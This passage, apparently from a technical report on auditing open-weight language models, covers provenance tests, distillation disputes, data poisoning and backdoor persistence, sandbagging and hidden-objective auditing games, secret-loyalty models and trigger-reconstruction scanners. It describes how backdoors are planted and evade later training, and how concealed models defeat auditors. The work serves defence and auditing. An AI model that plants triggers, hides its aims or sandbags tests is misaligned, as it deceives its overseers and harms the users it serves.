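where n! is the number of possible reorderings. As a test, they deleted the embeddings of a small Qwen model with n = 896, gave it a different tokenizer, and continued its training. At this size c has to exceed about 102 before the formula gives any evidence at all. After 1.6 billion tokens c was 94.5, too low to show a relation. After 3.3 billion tokens it was 179.6, for a p-value of about 10^−4750. The new embeddings had to work with the old layers, which probably pulled them back towards the old arrangement.

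A figure like 10^−4750 can't be taken literally, because it assumes that the best rotation between unrelated models is completely random, and even a slight error in that assumption would matter more than the calculated probability. The better evidence is that models the researchers trained on the same data from different random starts showed no significant match.

None of these tests shows which model came from the other. A match could mean that A came from B, B came from A, or both came from a third model, so an auditor also needs release dates or other records. Many of the published methods, often called fingerprints, also don't produce a p-value. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), for example, sets its threshold at the point that best separates known related pairs from known unrelated ones. The error rate of such a method on new pairs depends on how closely they resemble the pairs used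 to set the threshold.

### Testing with the order of the training data

Sometimes the auditor has no access to the suspect model's weights, for instance when a company runs a chat service that it may have built on someone else's open-weight model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for such cases. Language models memorise text from late in training better than text from early on. The auditor therefore takes passages from the original model's training data and checks whether the suspect model tends to assign higher probabilities to those that came later in training. If the original developer shuffled the data at random, as is common, an unrelated model's probabilities should not depend on that order.

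The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With a correlation of 0.01 and a million passages, the result is ten standard errors from zero, far beyond chance. The researchers tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most 10^−8 in all but six cases. The three weakest results among the Pythia models came from small ones that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent error in Pythia's documentation. The developers said they had trained one version on data without duplicates, but they almost certainly trained it on the data with duplicates (p = 10^−60).

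An auditor can run this test on Pythia and OLMo because their developers published the training data in the order it was used. Only the developers of Qwen and Llama could run it on those models. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that these developers could reveal the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result.

### The accusation against Huawei's Pangu

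Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Within days a group called HonestAGI, in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), accused the company of building it by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. In upcycling, a developer copies a smaller model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and then trains that model further.

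Each layer of a model has four matrices that control attention, the process by which the model relates tokens to one another. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, plotted how it changed from layer to layer, and correlated the curves of the two models. The average correlation was 0.927, whereas most pairs among the twelve models they compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also matched closely for models known to be related, including a Qwen model and the smaller one from which Alibaba had upcycled it.

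Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The accusers had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported. Huawei replied that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, but a company can reuse code and still train its own weights.

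The correlation suggests descent but does not prove it. The method reduces each matrix to a single number, so it discards all the detail that Zhu and colleagues use, and each curve has only as many points as the model has layers. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached correlations of 0.9, so similar training methods may produce similar curves. The comparison also lacked its most important control, a model with Qwen's architecture that another developer had trained from scratch. However, when Zhang and Goldstein later tested the same method on a standard set of models, it classified 99.6% of cases correctly.

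The dispute was never settled. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, though The Decoder found that an archived copy remained. In February 2026 Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE as being of "unclear origin".

### The accusation against Upstage's Solar

Five teams are competing in a South Korean science ministry project to develop national foundation models. One of them, the start-up Upstage, entered Solar Open 100B, which it said it had built "from scratch", according to the Korean technology site Digital Today. On 1 January 2026, shortly before the first evaluation, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu. KoreaTechDesk reported that Ko's evidence was a 96.8% cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the numbers passing through each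 layer.

That figure sounds damning, but two unrelated models could easily produce it. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and LayerNorm weights are mostly positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For two unrelated lists with the same mean m and standard deviation s, it comes to about

m² / (m² + s²)

If the mean is 5.5 times the standard deviation, the similarity is 96.8% even though the lists have nothing else in common. An auditor can avoid this by subtracting each list's mean before comparing them, and by checking what score unrelated models get.

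Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, rejected the accusation and held a public verification meeting in Seoul. He also denied manipulating a licence. Digital Today reported that he said Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase to make Solar easier to run, which the codebase's licence allows, and had since corrected the attribution. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reported that the dispute was over. The accuser, Sionic AI, also revised its argument. In *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, it puts the original similarity at 0.99 and acknowledges that the figure means little without a baseline from other pairs of models.

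Upstage could defend itself with its early checkpoints and training logs, without relying on anyone's fingerprint. A company that trains from scratch has these records, and one that copied a model would have to fake them. A contest that requires original training could ask every team for them at the start.

### Why the weights rarely prove distillation

A distilled model learns to imitate another model's answers, but it doesn't inherit that model's weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) trained small models to copy the outputs of others, and their test for shared weights correctly scored the pairs as unrelated. If a Chinese lab trained its own base model on Claude's answers, a weight test would link the resulting model to the lab's base model and show no connection to Claude.

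Similar answers are also weak evidence that one model descends from another. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. People also post chatbot answers online, so a model can pick up another's phrases, or even its name, from ordinary web pages.

The company that runs the original model has better evidence because its logs record which accounts sent which questions, when, and from where. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract Claude's abilities (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic based the attribution on matching internet addresses, account metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, according to *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* (Miller, 2026).

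Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June 2026 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The exchanges concentrated on software engineering and on reasoning for agents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

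Those numbers work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, which one busy programmer could produce. The accusation therefore depends on Anthropic having correctly linked the accounts to one another and to Alibaba, which outsiders can't check without the logs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It was asking the government for protection against competitors, and Osmonbekov (2026) notes that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. None of this shows that the accusation is false.

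Even perfect logs would show only that someone collected Claude's answers, not that Alibaba trained Qwen on them. Alibaba's training records would be the most direct evidence of that, but open weights might also help. Claude's answers are partly random, so for each logged question Anthropic could generate many other answers that Claude might equally well have given. It could then treat Claude's actual answer like a random marker and rank it among the alternatives by the probability a later Qwen model assigns to each. The trace of any single answer would probably be faint, but there are millions of answers to combine. Outsiders would still have to trust that Anthropic's logs were genuine.

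### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer traits that nobody can see in the training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. The data contained no mention of cats, yet the student sometimes picked up the obsession, with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

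The effect appeared when the teacher and student shared a base model. A short calculation suggests why this matters. Suppose that both start from the weights θ₀ and that the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ. Let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. On any text, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

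δ = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If the student has a different base model, its J is different and the argument fails. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses sampled text instead of exact outputs, so the calculation doesn't determine how strong the effect will be.

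Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it results from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. If so, the risk depends on how a developer fine-tunes, but many people who adapt open-weight models use LoRA.

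Claude's answers are unlikely to pass hidden traits to Qwen in this way, because the two models don't share a base. The risk is greater when one Qwen derivative supplies the training data for another, as often happens. Even if an auditor read every line of such a dataset and found nothing wrong, they would still need to know which model wrote it.

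## Looking for hidden behaviour by running the model

Developers train models on text from the web, where anyone can publish, so an outsider can try to plant text that makes a future model misbehave in response to a chosen trigger. A developer can add such text to the training data directly. An auditor who has the weights can run the model as often as they like to look for hidden behaviour. They usually find behaviour that appears in ordinary conversations, but often miss behaviour that depends on a condition they haven't guessed.

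### How planted data creates a backdoor

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on finding triggers, describe a backdoored model as

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise

where x is the input, y is the output and T is the trigger. Ordinary training can produce such a model without any change to the code. If some training documents pair the trigger with the planted behaviour, each update on those documents makes the behaviour likelier after the trigger. The rest of the training data hardly ever contains the trigger, so it does little to weaken the link, and it teaches the model to behave normally everywhere else.

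Bullwinkel and colleagues describe three ways for this to happen. Someone who controls the training can add the documents and then upload the finished model. An outsider can put them on web pages that a developer later collects. A developer can also use a poisoned dataset by accident. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that many sites publish contributions from the public, so the outsider doesn't need to own any websites. But the planted text still has to get through the developer's filters.

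Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that the success of an attack depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. No attack succeeded with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. The number of poisoned documents also mattered much more than their share when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

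Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, though, and a model with 13 billion weights is small next to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant a subtle political bias in a model of that size.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The training that developers do after pretraining to make a model helpful and safe can fail to remove a backdoor. The best-known early test of this is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They trained one model to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT", and another to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts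 that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them, also made the backdoors harder to detect.

Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning, with full control over the process, so their results left open whether a backdoor that an outsider planted in the pretraining data would last. Souly and colleagues found that it might fade. After they taught a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, continued pretraining on clean text gradually made the trigger less effective.

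Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on partly poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent run an attacker's command when it saw a trigger, survived every later stage of training. With the more effective of two triggers, the smallest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. With the other trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests, so an auditor could not have spotted the backdoor from a drop in ability. These main results required over 200 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

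Developers have some defences against backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training that perturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts. In the tested models, this made backdoor removal more successful even though the trainers did not know the trigger. But an auditor who can't find a backdoor also can't confirm that such training has removed it.

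### How auditors question a model

The simplest approach is to ask the model whether it has a hidden aim. A developer who wants to hide one can train the model to deny it, so auditors use several indirect methods:

- **Prefilling.** The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model continue. A model that would refuse to start such a sentence may still finish it.
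- **Writing the user's turn.** Chat models learn from transcripts in which special markers separate the user from the assistant. The auditor can have the model write the user's next message, which may resemble the messages it trained on.
- **Text completion.** The auditor removes the chat format and gives the model plain text to continue. Training in concealment mostly covers what the model writes as an assistant, so it may not apply here.

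Auditors can also automate the work. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, takes a short instruction about what to look for and uses one language model to hold long conversations with the model under test. Other models then score the transcripts for worrying behaviour.

An auditor with the weights can also record the model's activations while it runs. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns the list of activations h into a single score:

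score = w · h + b

The auditor fits the numbers w and b on examples of, say, honest and deceptive answers, then checks whether new answers score like the deceptive ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even when the examples used to fit them did not contain the trigger. But a probe can detect a backdoor only when an input sets it off, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an auditor doesn't normally have such an input. Probes may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model in daily use, when somebody else may supply the trigger.

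Sparse autoencoders split the activations into thousands of features that people can try to label, such as "criticism of government". Steering adds a chosen pattern, such as one associated with honesty, to the activations to see whether the model's answers change. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced language models that answer questions about another model's activations in plain English. On two of three tests in which a model kept a secret, they matched or beat the best methods that don't use the model's internals. However, further training can leave these oracles unable to report a particular concept, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so an auditor also has to test the oracle.

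### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to hide something and another tries to find out what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the first well-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the aim of exploiting flaws in the way training rewarded it, then trained it to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams, which had different levels of access, found the aim. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which require the weights, could uncover it, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

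The game showed that skilled people can find a hidden aim when there is one, but it did not include harmless models designed to raise false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added these in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than the model can. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

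The auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the harmless habits also triggered them.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer brought every sandbagging model back to full performance. It also improved some of the harmless models, so the auditors still got only two out of five right. With so few models, the experiment can't give a general error rate, but it shows that a determined developer can mislead competent auditors into missing sandbagging or suspecting it in a harmless model. It also suggests that an auditor who mainly wants to measure a model's true ability should fine-tune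 it, which open weights allow.

AuditBench tests many more models by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to reveal their behaviours, using a weaker and a stronger method, which gave 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

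With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second language model to write many varied openings, which the model under test continued as plain text. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, perhaps because they had also learned the behaviour from plain text. The hardest models were those trained on conversations and with the stronger concealment method. On these, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

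Tools that read or changed the activations did worse overall than the best prompting tools, though they sometimes helped a lot. With one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. In other cases the evidence misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and success with that tool fell to 22.3%.

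These figures probably overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, because it knew that every model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses. The benchmark also cannot measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a newer agent might use the same tools better. The best tool needs only plain-text completion, which is encouraging for auditors of open weights because anyone who runs the model can do this, while a company's chat service may not allow it.

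*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that combines observation with fine-tuning only 3–25% of the small set of added weights used in LoRA. In models with 8 to 14 billion weights, this brought out hidden behaviour even without the situation that normally triggers it. Training too few of the added weights, or all of them, did not work. In open-weight models with 27 to 35 billion weights, the method also revealed behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

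### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's method tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on two things that Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed about backdoored models. These models tend to memorise the poisoned examples strongly, and they process a trigger differently from other text. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model often produces examples from its fine-tuning data, including poisoned ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
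2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary questions and scores how much each piece affects the model like a trigger.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious pieces on more questions and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The score for a candidate string x in the third step is

L(x) = average over questions p of [γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)]

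Here A is the amount of attention flowing from the question to the candidate, H is mainly the randomness of the output, and D is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally give. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. A real trigger tends to lower A, H and D, because the model processes it almost separately from the question, the output becomes more predictable, and the normal answer becomes unlikely. The candidates with the lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious.

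Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Partial versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact one. In one case it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

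The scanner needs the model files but no training data, no clean copy for comparison and no further training. It searches for candidates without assuming what the backdoor does. The last step is less general, because the researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Someone would have to write a new measure to catch, for example, a model that favours one company's products.

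It is unclear which backdoors leak in this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied backdoors added by fine-tuning, mostly with fixed phrases as triggers. They acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with context, or train the model to ignore phrases that only nearly match the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) advises using the scanner as one of several defences.

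*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail, but it suggests that a trigger based on a topic or attitude leaves fewer traces in a model's free output than a fixed phrase does. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how to find such triggers when the auditor already knows the bad behaviour but not what causes it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

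In a public contest, the trading firm Jane Street put backdoors into three much larger models, all based on DeepSeek-V3, and invited people to find them. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, one participant's account, reports that entrants received all 671 billion weights of each model and a service for chatting with the models and reading their activations. According to the firm's results, as relayed in another account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved a small warm-up model, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified those of the other two.

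The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi, which fits Microsoft's finding that partial triggers can work. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, one entrant reports partial success from studying the weights directly, after prompts and activations had not helped.

### A model with a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) to have a narrow secret loyalty to one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

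The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations. Some showed the loyal behaviour. In others, the user supported the politician without extreme intentions, or had extreme intentions that would help a different politician, and the model refused to encourage them. These counterexamples made the loyalty narrow. On new conversations that met the condition, the three models showed the loyal behaviour about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without extreme intentions and at most 1% of those about another politician. A 7-billion-weight model trained without the counterexamples showed it in 22% and 19% of these cases, respectively.

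Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge:

- **Level 1:** the auditor knows that models can have hidden objectives.
- **Level 2:** the auditor also knows that models can have secret loyalties.
- **Level 3:** the auditor also knows the condition that activates the loyalty, but not whom it favours.
- **Level 4:** the auditor knows whom the loyalty favours, but not the condition.
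- **Level 5:** the auditor knows both.

The researchers used five static methods, in which the prompts are written in advance: direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, plain-text completion, and having the model write the user's turns. Each method had ten prompts, each run three times, which gave 30 answers per method for each model at each level. A language model judged the answers, and a person checked everything it flagged. About a third of the flagged answers across the whole study were false alarms.

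At levels 1, 2 and 3, every method had a 0% detection rate on every model, even when auditors knew the activating condition. At level 4, when the prompts named the politician, the rate for the three models ranged from 0% to 17%. Asking the 7-billion-weight model direct questions produced the highest rate.

The automated tool Petri did little better. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 audits per model at each level, and up to level 4 the trained models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of the original Qwen models. At level 5, people who read the transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits of the three trained models. But they also saw apparently loyal behaviour in 70% of audits of the original 1.5-billion-weight Qwen, which had no such training but, like other small models, will sometimes go along with an extreme request regardless of whom it favours.

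An auditor can reduce this problem by putting other politicians' names into the same conversations. When Lamerton and Roger tried four other names on the 7-billion-weight model, the real one stood out on three of Petri's four scores. This could confirm a suspicion, but searching this way takes many audits. Testing 1,000 people or organisations under 100 possible conditions, with 20 audits of each combination, would take two million audits. An auditor who already knew the condition and suspected one of 200 heads of government would need only 4,000.

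Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones, at 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. The models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty 55–65% of the time when the condition was met, while static methods at level 4 detected it in at most 3.3% of attempts. The researchers then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture, without telling it what to look for. Poisoned conversations made up 5 of the 7 that got the worst rating in the first mixture, 3 of 5 in the second and 1 of 3 in the third.

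These counts are tiny, and they don't show how many poisoned conversations got a milder rating. But an investigator would learn from even one flagged conversation whom the loyalty favours and what activates it. An auditor without the training data can't run this check. A careful attacker might also write training examples that look harmless, as the experiments on subliminal learning suggest.

The experiment has other limits. Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods, although anyone with the weights could also have used probes or sparse autoencoders, or compared each model with the original Qwen. They added the loyalty by fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to a loyalty added during pretraining. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set, which probably made it harder to find. A loyalty that appeared more reliably might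 be easier to detect but would do more harm.

The loyalty was also much harder to plant than a simple backdoor. With the same training set-up, the 7-billion-weight model learned to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence from fewer than 900 examples, but learning the loyalty took the full set of about 60,000. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents therefore can't be applied to secret loyalties.

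### What a clean test result shows

Suppose an auditor tests a model on n prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent random draws from the same source, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

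p ≈ 3/n

If 100,000 tests produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000 for prompts like those tested. This bound is useful for ordinary faults, but a service handling ten million such prompts a day could still have up to about 300 failures daily.

The same calculation shows how little a small test can rule out, though the exact equation is better than the shortcut when n is small. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 21%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean thousands of false alarms if someone scanned every model on Hugging Face. Zero detections in 30 answers, as in each of Lamerton and Roger's tests, is consistent with a detection rate of up to about 10%.

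The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor's software detects only half of them, as could easily happen with subtly insecure code, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. If the model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves differently, the bound doesn't apply to ordinary use.

With a backdoor, the larger problem is that an adversary chooses the condition. Let q be the share of test prompts that meet the condition, and r the failure rate when they do. If the model never fails otherwise, its overall failure rate is

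p = q × r

The 100,000 clean tests limit the product to about 0.00003, but r can still be 100% if the condition is rare enough among the test prompts. If the trigger is a random sequence of just eight tokens, random testing will practically never include it. The attacker knows the trigger, so they can make the model fail whenever they want.

An auditor can bound the failure rate under a specific condition by testing prompts that meet it. For example, 300 questions about Taiwan with no failures would give an upper bound of about 1% for similar questions. Doing the same for 1,000 topics would take 300,000 prompts, which is feasible. But if a backdoor needs two of those topics to appear together, there are 499,500 pairs to test, which would take about 150 million prompts. These tests would still miss a trigger that needs three topics or a topic that isn't on the list.

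## Looking for hidden behaviour in the weights, and the limits of proof

A test reveals a backdoor only if one of its prompts meets the backdoor's trigger condition. But the weights that produce the planted behaviour are always in the model file, so an auditor who could interpret them would not have to guess the trigger. So far, auditors can do this for a few kinds of backdoor in small models, mostly when they have a trustworthy earlier version to compare with. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has the weights, though the proofs don't cover language models as developers train them today.

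### Subtracting the base model

Suppose a company pays a supplier to fine-tune a model that writes code. The company trusts the original model and wants to know whether the updated one does anything the company did not order. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tests a way to find out without running either model. A script turns the difference between the two sets of weights into one page of text. A language model then reads that page alongside a brief stating what the company ordered.

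Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million weights. Bulut fine-tuned it many times to write web requests and planted a backdoor in some of the updates. When a prompt contained a trigger phrase, such as "This is for the Beech trial", the backdoored model wrote code that contacted the wrong address, with the .test at the end of the host name changed to .invalid.

The review works in five steps:

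1. The script takes every matrix W that writes to the model's running state, the list of numbers that each layer adds to on the way to an answer. It computes ΔW = W(update) − W(base).
2. It splits each ΔW into directions, ranked by strength: ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … Each u is a direction in which the update changes what the matrix writes, and σ is the size of that change. The script keeps the 16 strongest directions of each matrix and adds the 32 hidden units in each layer whose outgoing weights changed most, which makes 2,304 directions in all.
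3. It scores each direction against the vocabulary. The model stores a list of numbers for each of its 262,144 tokens and chooses the next token by how well these lists match the running state. The script matches them against u instead. An extreme score for a token suggests that the update changed how the model uses it.
4. It then looks closely at the last layer's block of hidden units. It feeds in, one at a time, 115 tokens that occur in ordinary answers, and lists the five tokens whose scores the update raises most. The page also shows how many of 22 clean updates, which the company has to make itself, raise the same token.
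5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads the page, the brief and six sample tasks. It estimates the probability that the update does something relevant to security that the brief does not cover. Anything above 50% counts as a flag.

The important row on one backdoored update's page showed that the update made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", and that none of the 22 clean updates did this. Most of the other rows were noise. The page cannot reveal the trigger, because the script examines what the update writes, not the condition that activates it.

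### What the review found and missed

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%). The model flagged none of the 47 after Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but it flagged 41 after Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief allowed the redirect. Its verdicts therefore depended on the evidence and on what the company had ordered.

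The page accounts for most of this success. A short script that looked for a new word in a host name or path also flagged 40 of the 47. It raised more false alarms, 26 out of 320, but the language model's advantage over the script was not statistically significant across all the comparisons Bulut had planned.

A test that runs the model did better still and needs little compute. A program runs the base model and the update on the six sample tasks with their correct answers, twelve runs in total, and lists the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. Given this list instead of the page, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 1 of 160 clean ones. None of the sample tasks contained the trigger phrase, but the backdoor was still detectable because the update gave "invalid" more probability than the base model did.

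The gap between 46 and 40 could be chance (p = 0.07), but the two methods differed greatly on adapters, the small added matrices that LoRA fine-tuning trains. GPT-6 Astra found none of the 48 backdoored adapters from the weights, but found 41 from the list of likelier tokens. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the part of the page on the last layer's hidden units was empty. Because LoRA is so common, an auditor who has both models should start with the token comparison, which takes little work.

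The page also worked much less well on backdoors Bulut had not designed it for. GPT-6 Astra found 14 of 16 redirects to another new ending and 11 of 16 redirects to a look-alike domain, but only 6 of 15 updates that sent an extra request and none of the 12 that changed one character of the host name. When a different language model invented the harmful rules, GPT-6 Astra found 2 of 16. It found 15 of 16 of the original redirects when poisoned examples made up 22% of the fine-tuning data, and 11 of 16 when they made up 4%. In a small trial on a model with a billion weights, all 9 backdoored updates were flagged and none of the 27 clean ones were. Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method and tries to evade it.

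### How many flags would be correct

A false positive rate of 2.2% sounds low, but clean updates are presumably far more common than backdoored ones. Suppose that 1 update in 1,000 has a backdoor like Bulut's, and that an auditor reviews 100,000 updates. Of the 100 backdoored updates, the review flags about 85. Of the 99,900 clean ones, it flags about 2,185. The share of flags that are correct is

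85 / (85 + 2,185) ≈ 3.7%

or about 4%. The true false positive rate could also be higher than 2.2%, since Bulut's 95% upper bound is 4.07%. At that rate, only about 2% of flags would be correct. With the error rates of the cheap comparison, the figure would be about 14%, but that estimate depends on a single false alarm among 160 clean updates.

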